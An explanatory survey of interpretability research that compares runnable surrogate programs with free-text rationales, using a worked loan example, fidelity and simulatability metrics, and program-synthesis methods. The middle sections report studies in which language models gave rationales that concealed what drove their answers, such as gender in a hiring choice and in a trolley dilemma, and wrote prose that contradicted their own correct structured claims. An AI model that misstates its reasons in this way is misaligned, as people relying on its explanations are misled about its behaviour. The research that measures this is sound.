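# Executable programs as explanations of model predictions, compared with free-text rationales

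## What a program explanation is and what it is meant to fix

A program explanation is code that anyone can run to help explain a machine-learning model's prediction. Like the model, it takes an input and returns an output. The more familiar alternative is the free-text rationale, an explanation in ordinary language, usually written by the model that made the prediction. Both address the difficulty of understanding a neural network's predictions from its weights. A network uses millions or billions of these numbers to turn an input into an output, and a person who reads them learns little about why it rejected a particular loan application.

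*Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) proposed explaining opaque classifiers with short programs. Since then, some researchers have had language models write code that a computer runs to get the answer, while others have replaced small parts of a network with readable Python. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) lists three classes of written explanation: free text, highlights (which pick out words of the input) and structured explanations. *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) places programs in the structured class.

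### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse small loans. An applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, pays 1,100 of it towards existing debts and missed one payment last year. The model refuses her. A free-text rationale might read:

> Your debt payments are too high for your income. A recent missed payment also counted against you.

A program explanation of the same refusal might be:

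```python
def decide(income, debt, missed):
    if debt / income > 0.40: return "refuse"
    if missed > 0 and debt / income > 0.30: return "refuse"
    return "approve"
```

The program refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, or 30% if they have missed a payment, and approves everyone else. This applicant's payments take 46% of her income, so the first test returns "refuse".

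Suppose a second applicant earns 3,000 euros, pays 1,000 towards debts and has missed no payments. Two careful readers of the two sentences could disagree about his case, because the sentences don't specify whether a third of income is "too high". The program returns "approve" for everyone who runs it. If the bank's model refuses him, the program is wrong about the model in this case, and nobody needs to argue about how to interpret the program. The bank can also run the program on a thousand past applications and count how often its output matches the model's decision.

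### Faithfulness, plausibility, fidelity, simulatability

A count of matches measures one of several qualities that researchers distinguish in explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two that earlier authors had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Both accounts of the refusal are unfaithful if the model reacted to the applicant's postcode. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. A loan officer would probably accept either account even if the postcode had decided the matter, since lenders do worry about debt.

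Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that no test of faithfulness should involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. That leaves researchers with indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same explanations. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

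Fidelity, the indirect measure suited to programs, is the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. If the four-line program agrees with the bank's model on 930 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 93%. Only an explanation that can make decisions itself has a fidelity. A person has to apply a prose rationale, so the measure for prose is simulatability, which is how well someone holding the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The bank could give a loan officer the two-sentence rationale and count how many of the model's next hundred decisions she predicts correctly.

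The officer's test has two versions, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes from earlier work. In forward simulation, she sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees the original applicant, the decision and the explanation, then predicts the decision for the same applicant with debt payments of 800 euros. The program still refuses the applicant under its 30% rule, but the prose rationale leaves the outcome unclear. In forward simulation, a rationale that restates the decision gives the answer away, so the officer scores well without learning anything about the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for this leak and allows the simulator to be another trained model instead of a person.

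Researchers disagree about whether simulatability belongs under faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents it as a shift in focus from the model's internals to usefulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses it to capture usefulness, but cites a view that it is a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model makes the predictions.

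Fidelity looks more objective, but a single percentage hides a choice of inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the choice explicit for models that output a probability. The tester first settles on a distribution of inputs and draws $n$ of them. If the model gives the $i$-th input a probability $m_i$ and the explanation gives it $e_i$, the estimated disagreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-m_i)^2,$$

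the average squared gap between the two probabilities, where a smaller figure means higher fidelity. Draw the inputs from a different distribution and the figure changes. The four lines might match the bank's model closely for salaried applicants in their thirties and badly for pensioners, and both results would be correct.

Fidelity also does not measure whether the model's predictions are correct. A program that perfectly imitates a bank model's decisions, including its mistaken refusals, has a fidelity of 100%. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear models built to imitate a neural network matched it closely but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

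Matching outputs also don't prove matching reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that inferring one from the other requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If heavily indebted people cluster in a few postcodes, for example, the program could use debt and agree with the bank's model on 930 of 1,000 applicants, even though the model used postcodes and never the debt figures. The 70 mismatches are firm evidence against the program, much stronger than the evidence the 930 matches provide for it. Because any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere, Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks or regions of the input, rather than requiring a perfect match.

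### Surrogate programs and answer-producing programs

So far the four lines have been a surrogate program. Someone fits a surrogate afterwards to imitate all or part of a model, and the model did not use it. Singh and colleagues build theirs from outside the model by varying the input at random, recording the model's output for each variant, and searching for a short program that matches those outputs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, fit programs to attention heads, the components of a language model that set how much each word draws on the others.

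The same code could instead be an answer-producing program, which makes the decision rather than explaining it. Suppose the bank has no scoring model and gives a language model its written lending policy and the applicant's file. The language model writes the four lines and a call with her figures, Python runs them, and the bank takes the output as the decision. Lyu contrasts this approach with prose reasoning, using a school math problem about a grove that grows from 15 trees to 21. In the prose version, the language model writes out the subtraction and then the answer, 6. In the program version, it writes Python that stores 15 and 21 and subtracts, and the computer calculates the 6.

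Even when a language model writes its reasons before its answer, it still generates the answer itself, word by word, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the answer follows from those reasons. Running a program to produce the answer fixes this. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic puzzle into symbolic notation and a deterministic solver derives the answer, so the reasoning is faithful provided the translation is correct. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lyu and colleagues, guarantees only that the answer follows from the code, and its guarantee doesn't cover how the language model came to write that code. On this account, even a mistranslated policy yields a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. Running the code also doesn't explain why the language model chose 40% rather than 35%. The model's reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes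 before its final output, may or may not help explain that choice.

When a program produces the system's answer, its output always matches that answer, so measuring its fidelity on that case is uninformative. Running the program on the next applicant doesn't show what the system will decide for him either, because the language model will write a new program for his file, perhaps with different thresholds. The grove program can't be run on another case at all because it has no inputs to change.

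The distinction matters most when a run fails. Both tests divide by income, so an applicant with no income causes a division-by-zero error, and the Python program stops without returning anything. If the four lines are a surrogate, the bank's model has still made its decision, but the applicant gets no explanation of it. If the four lines produce the answer, there is no decision, and the bank must try again, use another method or leave her waiting. In either setting, an experimenter can record an error token, a reserved value used in place of a result when a program crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing usable. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the program returns a usable result. A surrogate can have high fidelity where it runs but poor coverage overall, so the rule for scoring failures affects the comparison. Hayes and colleagues give malformed programs a score of zero.

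### Interpreters and sandboxes

Python code needs an interpreter to run, which is software that reads the source text and executes its instructions in order. Code that a language model has just written may run before anyone has read it. A loop with a faulty exit condition never ends, a badly built table can fill the machine's memory, and a line that deletes files or sends data over the network does harm as soon as it runs. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the program's time and memory and restricts its access to files and the network. When a program exceeds a limit, the sandbox stops it, and the experimenter gets an error or no output instead of an answer. A sandbox is useful even for programs as short as four lines of arithmetic when there are many of them. Hayes and colleagues ended up with 1,664 programs, which few people would want to check by eye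 before running.

### Reasons for code and reasons for prose

One reason Hayes and colleagues give for using programs is that natural-language descriptions can be ambiguous and hard to formalise, whereas code is readable and can be formally checked. The loan example partly supports this. The program makes the arithmetic behind "too high" exact, but its inputs still have names from ordinary language, and the code does not define whether a payment one day late counts towards `missed`.

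The rule in a model's explanation may also differ from the rule it uses. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) deals with visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two sets of pictures. A model's explanation might give the rule as spirals versus everything else when the model actually relies on an incidental cue. When the rule is an executable program, the program itself sorts the pictures, and its intermediate steps help locate mistakes. Singh and colleagues add that programs can express decision trees, rule lists, linear models and any mixture of them, and that a longer program can be more accurate but harder to read. They also hope to use software analysis tools to assess properties such as privacy automatically. The first line of `decide` shows that the program never receives a postcode, though the model it imitates may still use one.

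Finally, a program can replace the thing it describes, which a free-text rationale cannot do. Hayes and colleagues replace attention heads in a network with their programs and measure how the network's behaviour changes. A bank could likewise run its past applications through the four-line program and examine every decision that changed.

One argument for prose is that more people can read it. Singh and colleagues count on a growing group of people who can read programs, but most loan applicants can't. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues for connected narrative, which relates the factors to one another and to the applicant's circumstances instead of only listing their weights. However, the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that model-written prose is more plausible than other kinds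 of explanation but is not guaranteed to be faithful.

Some reasons are also hard to express in code. In the picture puzzles, natural language did better when the rule involved high-level concepts, while programs did better at exact calculation. If a loan officer writes that a business plan is too optimistic, a colleague can understand and dispute that judgment. A program would have to replace optimism with a number, such as forecast sales divided by last year's sales, which would be a different test.

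An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract of 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that she was entitled to learn which of her data the assessment had used and how, and that an algorithm alone would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A program can supply such statements in a form that people can understand without knowing Python. For example, under the four-line program, the first applicant would have needed about 3,667 euros a month with the missed payment on her record and 2,750 without it.

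In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. A company with sole access to its model can select the comparisons that make it look good, and outsiders have no easy way to notice. Langenbucher and Bauer would give a neutral body direct access to the model and let it produce the explanations. Publishing a surrogate program would not by itself meet their objection, because the company could fit that program selectively too. Measuring the program's fidelity requires the model's predictions on inputs chosen by someone other than the company, but not access to the model's internals.

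## How well free-text rationales predict what a model does

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's free-text rationales were faithful by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. The first was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. The second was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of trials and age in 62%, but never gender.

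Matton and colleagues then swapped only the candidates' genders. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would still have preferred Candidate B, who was now a man. Instead it chose Candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation from before the swap cited B's problem-solving skills, and one from after it cited A's age and experience. The explanations still never mentioned gender, so a reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that it influenced the choice.

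Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, they change the concept and measure how far the model's answers shift. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ before the change and $p'(y)$ after it, the shift is

$$\sum_y p'(y)\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)},$$

which is zero when the answers stay the same. The gender swap gives about 0.42. They also record how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender was 0%. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two figures across all its concepts, so explanations score well when they cite influential concepts often and the others rarely. With this method they found explanations that hid social bias, and others that misstated which evidence had influenced a model's answers to medical questions.

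### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The gender swap exposed the preference because the experimenters suspected gender in the first place. Counterfactual simulation doesn't depend on such a suspicion. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it in four steps:

1. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer (heart disease or not) with an explanation.
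2. The experimenters pick a similar case that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It also makes this prediction with the explanation added.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the experimenters check both predictions.

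The explanation gets credit only for the improvement. A predictor that is right 90% of the time without help has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest one possible. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

Explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the accuracy of predictions about what a model does from 72.50% to 82.05%, which reduced errors by 34.7%.

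Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, all released in 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The subjects included diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group of people or another. Except in the dilemmas, the changed cases were real records, which avoids inventing medically implausible patients. Explanations helped predict every model's answers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The gains fell short of 100% partly because the models' answers were somewhat random. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%.

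Some explanations failed badly despite these averages. The gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations by Google's Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse than having no explanation (−30.4%). Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers on both sides were equal. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, although a reader relying on that explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

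### How much of the gain is about the model

An explanation can improve predictions without containing information about the particular model that wrote it. Sensible remarks about heart disease, for example, might help predict any competent model's diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from another family of models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But the same figures suggest that this self-knowledge accounts for only a small part of the gain. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family, so an outside model could supply almost nine-tenths of it.

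Explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a changed detail would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without explanations and 18.2% with them.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations of one model's answers to reading-comprehension questions also helped predict other models' answers. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Reasoning by Meta's Llama 3 added 24.0 points when the predictor forecast Llama 3's own answers and 18.2 on average when it forecast other models' answers. One of their examples suggests that reasoning carries over because it can include facts about the passage that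 help predict the answer of any model that reads it carefully. The new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine.

Evidence from odd behaviours in ordinary use is less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on real users' prompts, picked out unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`. The researchers then used such findings to train models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour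 were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested for self-knowledge and found none. They trained two models on identical data about one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found an advantage of a few points, because they compared written explanations rather than trained yes-or-no predictions. Still, the two results together are weak evidence that a model's rationale reflects knowledge of itself that another model lacks.

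### People gain more confidence than accuracy

All the predictors so far were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also gave the task to 28 people. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

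The participants' written reasons help explain the gap. Participants predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. Sometimes they relied instead on a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers dangerous.

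Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation. Averaged over several models and types of follow-up question, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Mayne and colleagues also found that stronger predictors gained less (about 5 points) than weaker ones (11 or 12), because the stronger ones made fewer mistakes to begin with. On questions that people also answered, the judge model matched the person's yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that a loan officer would learn as much from the same text.

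Making an explanation more convincing can also make it less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose edits to an input that would change their own decisions, then checked whether the edits worked. Larger models' edits worked more often. A prompt that used rationales to guide the edits made them smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but less likely to change the decision.

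### Predictors that bypass the explanation

The bank's loan officer could try to predict the model's decisions by working out which applicants deserve a loan. If she and the model are both usually right, she will score well without reading the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents evidence that language-model predictors do something similar. In its experiments, predictors sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by profession, using a description of the task and the category names. Without seeing explanations or examples of the other model's outputs, they matched those outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

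The experimenters chose test texts so that the other model was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would have matched that model only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a predictor must also reproduce at least 40% of the model's mistakes, which may happen because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations changed few of the predictions.

A predictor's accuracy with explanations includes cases it would have got right without them. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by subtracting its accuracy without explanations, but the resulting gain is still hard to interpret. A gain near zero could mean that the explanation was useless or that the predictor didn't use it. A large gain could mean that the explanation helped the predictor solve the problem itself, as the remark about the Office of Western Medicine may have done.

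One possible remedy is to tell the predictor explicitly to forecast the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself, as the prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does. However, when *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* told predictors to simulate the other model, their scores generally fell.

Experimenters can also replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0", so that a predictor can't just choose the category that fits the text. But an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. One that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon" beat all the other concept-based explanations tested, even though it contained nothing about how the model recognises a surgeon. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including this explanation as a comparison, testing more of the model's errors,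 and using tasks that the predictor can't easily solve alone. The paper's predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before they answered, so larger or reasoning models might make better use of explanations.

Measuring a surrogate program's fidelity by running it avoids this problem, because Python applies the four-line lending rule exactly as written, with no outside knowledge of lending to influence the result.

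### Explanations that favour the opposite answer

Zhao and Daumé's *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* uses a measure that needs no separate predictor. It is based on the requirement that a faithful explanation can't support both an answer and its opposite. GPT-4 violated this requirement when asked about a hotel review, citing the review's positive language both as evidence that the review was genuine and as evidence that it was fake.

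To measure consistency, they compare the model's confidence in its answer before and after the explanation enters the prompt. For a question $q$, an answer $a$, its opposite $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid q,e)}{P(\neg a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(\neg a\mid q)}.$$

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to a review being genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1. With its own explanation in the prompt, the probability falls to 60%, or 1.5 to 1. Using natural logarithms, the score is $\ln 1.5-\ln 4$, or about −0.98, which is negative because the explanation made the model less confident in the answer it was supposed to justify.

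On hotel and product reviews, scores were negative for 85.6% of explanations by Mistral 7B, 75.4% by Llama 2 13B and 61.7% by Yi 1.5 9B. The paper summarises these results by saying that more than 62% of explanations lack consistency. All three are small, old models, and Zhao and Daumé had first trained them to classify reviews, with a success rate above 90%. If a model is already almost certain of its answer, an explanation can barely raise its confidence, and unfamiliar text in the prompt may lower it whatever the text says. Some negative scores may therefore come from the set-up rather than from explanations that favour the opposite answer. The scores also depended on the prompt's wording, with rank correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 between versions.

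The measure was still useful for training. Zhao and Daumé sampled many explanations for each prediction and trained the models to prefer those with high scores. They then trained "student" models to imitate the original models from 10 or 20 predictions with explanations, and tested the students on new reviews without explanations. In the best case, a student of Yi 1.5 scored 67.8 out of 100 after training on predictions alone, 75.5 with the original explanations and 85.2 with the more consistent ones. In the weakest case, the more consistent explanations raised the score only 1.5 points above the result with the original ones.

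### Training rationales to carry a checker's verdict

That training acted on the words of the explanation, whereas the training in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) acted on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each word and uses to choose the next one. In the main test, a model read a short piece of code and produced a prose explanation and a set of structured claims about properties such as running time. A program checker supplied the correct claims. During training, a small added classifier averaged the hidden states across the prose and predicted the checker's verdict from them. Whenever the prediction was wrong, training adjusted the whole network to make the verdict easier to predict.

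The classifier learned to recover the verdict with a score of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% when the network had no such training. The structured claims were also correct, but the prose was not. One input was selection sort, a sorting algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. The structured claims gave that running time, but the prose described a different program: "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." Across the examples that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three options.

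A verdict can be readable in the hidden states without affecting the prose because reading it out and choosing words are separate operations. In the small GPT-2 model that they tested, each hidden state has 768 numbers. The classifier needs only some weighted combination of these numbers that tracks the verdict, and the part of the network that chooses words can ignore that combination. Leaving out a term for the structured claims, the quantity that training reduces is

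$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda L_{\text{verdict}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the error in reproducing the training texts word by word, $L_{\text{verdict}}$ is the classifier's error, and $\lambda$ weights the second relative to the first. $L_{\text{verdict}}$ falls when the verdict becomes readable, whatever words the model writes. Ananthula and Kumarappan raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10,000 without improving the prose. The classifier had become perfect within the first pass through the data, so its error was already close to zero and multiplying it had almost no effect.

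The information in the hidden states sometimes affected the model's claim. In a simpler test with artificial data, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the hidden states of one rationale with those of another. The model's structured claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without the special training. Hidden states can therefore determine a claim even when the accompanying prose is wrong.

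The result is limited because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the code models on explanations that didn't match the code, so $L_{\text{text}}$ rewarded irrelevant prose. Making the verdict readable did not overcome what the model had learned from these bad examples, but the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on accurate explanations would write false ones. As a remedy, Ananthula and Kumarappan propose reinforcement learning in which the checker scores the claims that the model actually writes.

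## Short programs fitted to a classifier's predictions

Singh and colleagues based their search for short programs on LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME also explains a single prediction from the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, but it fits a short weighted sum instead of a program. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the original input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully there.

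### One language for trees, rule lists and linear models

Singh and colleagues argue that nobody has to choose in advance among the existing readable alternatives to weighted sums, because a short program can express them all. A decision tree becomes nested if-else statements, and a rule list, which applies the first rule that fits, becomes a chain of conditions. The paper rewrites a published rule list for diagnosing lung cancer, depression and diabetes this way.

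A linear model can be written as one line of arithmetic, and sometimes as a simpler logical condition. For example, if a model adds one point for a missed payment and one for heavy debts, and refuses a loan when the total exceeds 1.5, the program `missed and heavy_debt` makes the same decisions. A program can also combine conditions and arithmetic, such as by applying a linear formula only to people who have missed a payment.

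Singh and colleagues wrote their examples of these conversions by hand. The harder task is to find a suitable program automatically.

### What the search minimises

They describe this task as an optimisation problem:

$$\hat p=\underset{p\in\mathcal P}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal L(f,p,Z,\Pi_x)+\Omega(p).$$

- $f$ is the classifier and $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining.
- $Z$ is a set of random variations on $x$, its "neighbours".
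- $\Pi_x$ gives each neighbour a weight, which is larger the more it resembles $x$.
- $p$ is a candidate program, and $\mathcal P$ is the set of all valid programs.
- $\mathcal L$, the loss, measures how badly the program's outputs match the classifier's on the weighted neighbours.
- $\Omega(p)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of lines.
- $\hat p$ is the program with the smallest total.

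LIME minimises the same kind of total over linear models. It calculates a neighbour's weight as $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is the distance from $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall. A neighbour at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has 0.02.

In the prototype, the penalty is a strict size limit. A program can be drawn as a tree in which every operator, feature and number is a node. The penalty is zero for programs with fewer than eight nodes and infinite for all others. The loss is the negative of a weighted F1 score, which for loan refusals is

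$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+A+B}.$$

$T$ is the weight of neighbours that both the classifier and the program refuse, $A$ is the weight of those only the program refuses, and $B$ is the weight of those only the classifier refuses. A perfect match scores 1.

There are too many possible programs to try them all, so the prototype searches by simulated annealing. It repeatedly grows, shrinks or replaces part of the current program at random. It keeps changes that reduce the loss. It sometimes also accepts changes that increase the loss, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape from mediocre programs that no small change improves.

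### Five neighbours and two rival programs

Take the refused loan applicant again, who earns 2,400 euros a month, pays 1,100 towards debts and has missed a payment. Suppose the search is comparing two programs, each of which refuses an applicant when its condition is true:

- the debt program, `debt > 0.4 * income`, with five nodes
- the payment program, `missed`, with one node

It tests them on five invented neighbours:

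| Income | Debt payments | Missed payment | Weight | Bank's model | Debt program | Payment program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,000 | yes | 0.9 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2,400 | 1,100 | no | 0.8 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 2,400 | 800 | yes | 0.4 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| 3,500 | 1,000 | yes | 0.2 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| 3,500 | 700 | no | 0.1 | approve | approve | approve |

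The payment program matches the model on four neighbours and the debt program on only three. But the payment program's one mistake is on a close neighbour with a weight of 0.8, while the debt program's two mistakes have a combined weight of 0.6. The debt program therefore wins:

$$F_1^{\text{debt}}=\frac{2(1.7)}{2(1.7)+0+0.6}=0.85,\qquad F_1^{\text{payment}}=\frac{2(1.5)}{2(1.5)+0+0.8}\approx0.79.$$

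The last neighbour affects neither score, because F1 ignores cases that both the model and the program approve.

If the search continues, it may find `missed or debt > 0.4 * income`, which has seven nodes and matches all five neighbours. It can't return the bank's two-threshold rule from the opening example, however well that rule matches, because the rule has 13 nodes in this language and exceeds the size limit.

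### What the prototype showed and what later work measured

Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on two public datasets, one of census records and one of hospital readmissions. On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression, then generated a program for one prediction by each classifier. They could check the programs for the decision trees against the path that the input took through the tree. The census program matched the tree and left out education, which made no difference to the prediction for that person. The hospital program was almost right but assumed that the patient was alive.

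These are illustrations. The paper has no table of fidelity and leaves user studies to future work, so it doesn't establish how often such programs match a classifier or whether they help anyone understand it.

Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, presented GPX, a method that evolves formulas by combining and mutating them and keeping the best. They explained 100 predictions by each of three kinds of model on each of 20 datasets, fitting each explanation to 1,000 neighbouring inputs. On the classification tasks, the evolved formulas matched the model on 89.9% of neighbours, compared with 85.2% for small decision trees and 65.8% for LIME. On the tasks with numerical outputs, formulas and trees did about equally well. However, Ferreira and colleagues scored each explanation on the same neighbours they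 had fitted it to, which favours flexible formulas over simple ones.

By late 2026 a language model could write far more faithful surrogates, but they were long. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. It could send a model any invented patient and receive a risk score, but it couldn't see how the model worked. The formulas it wrote accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula fitted by an analyst. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang say that people can test such a formula, but that a clinician can't take it in at a glance. These formulas also cover all patients, whereas an eight-node limit is plausible only for a program that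 covers one patient and others like them.

### Programs that always finish

Every program in the prototype's language always finishes, because the language has no loops or recursion (a program calling itself). A run evaluates at most seven nodes, each no more than once. The language also has no division, so an applicant with no income can't cause the division-by-zero error that stopped the opening example. A surrogate in this language therefore always returns an answer, though the answer may be wrong.

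Singh and colleagues hoped to add loops and variables later, which would let programs describe more complicated behaviour. But no general method can identify in advance every program that would run forever, so experimenters would need to limit how long each program runs.

The search for a program can also go on forever, even when every candidate is simple. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, look for a logical formula that describes a model within a region chosen by the user. One component proposes a formula, and another tests it on random inputs from the region. Any mismatch goes back to the first component, which must propose a formula that gets that input right. In round $i$, the number of test inputs is

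$$\left\lceil\frac{i\ln 2-\ln\delta}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With both set at 5%, the first round needs 74 inputs and the tenth needs 199. The tests get longer so that a poor formula can't pass simply because the method has made many attempts. If a formula passes, the user can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the model on at most 5% of inputs drawn in the same way. But if no formula in the chosen language is close enough to the model, the method may keep proposing new ones indefinitely. Neider and Ghosh show that restricting the language to finitely many formulas prevents this.

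### RICE and the traffic lights

RICE uses a richer language to describe a whole model instead of one prediction. Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, tested it on a small neural network for a simulated car. The network received the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it, and its output was stop or go. They trained it on 45,000 examples based on three rules, with 2% of the labels made deliberately noisy:

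- At a red light, stop if it is less than 60 metres away.
- At an amber light, stop if it is between 10 and 80 metres away.
- At a green light, go.

The network was about 99% accurate. Paçacı and colleagues probed it by fixing the colour, varying the distance one metre at a time and recording where the output changed. This reduced the network's behaviour to 12 examples. At amber, the output switched to "stop" at 9 metres rather than 10, and switched from it at 79 rather than 80. The examples therefore captured what the network had learned rather than the rules its designers intended.

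A program synthesiser then searched for a logic program consistent with the examples. It couldn't handle all three colours, so Paçacı and colleagues kept only the four examples for red. In ordinary notation, the resulting program is:

```python
if red == 1.0:
    go = 0.0 if distance < 0.6 else 1.0
```

Distances are in hundreds of metres, so the car stops when the light is less than 60 metres away. The synthesiser can produce recursive programs, but only ones that are guaranteed to finish.

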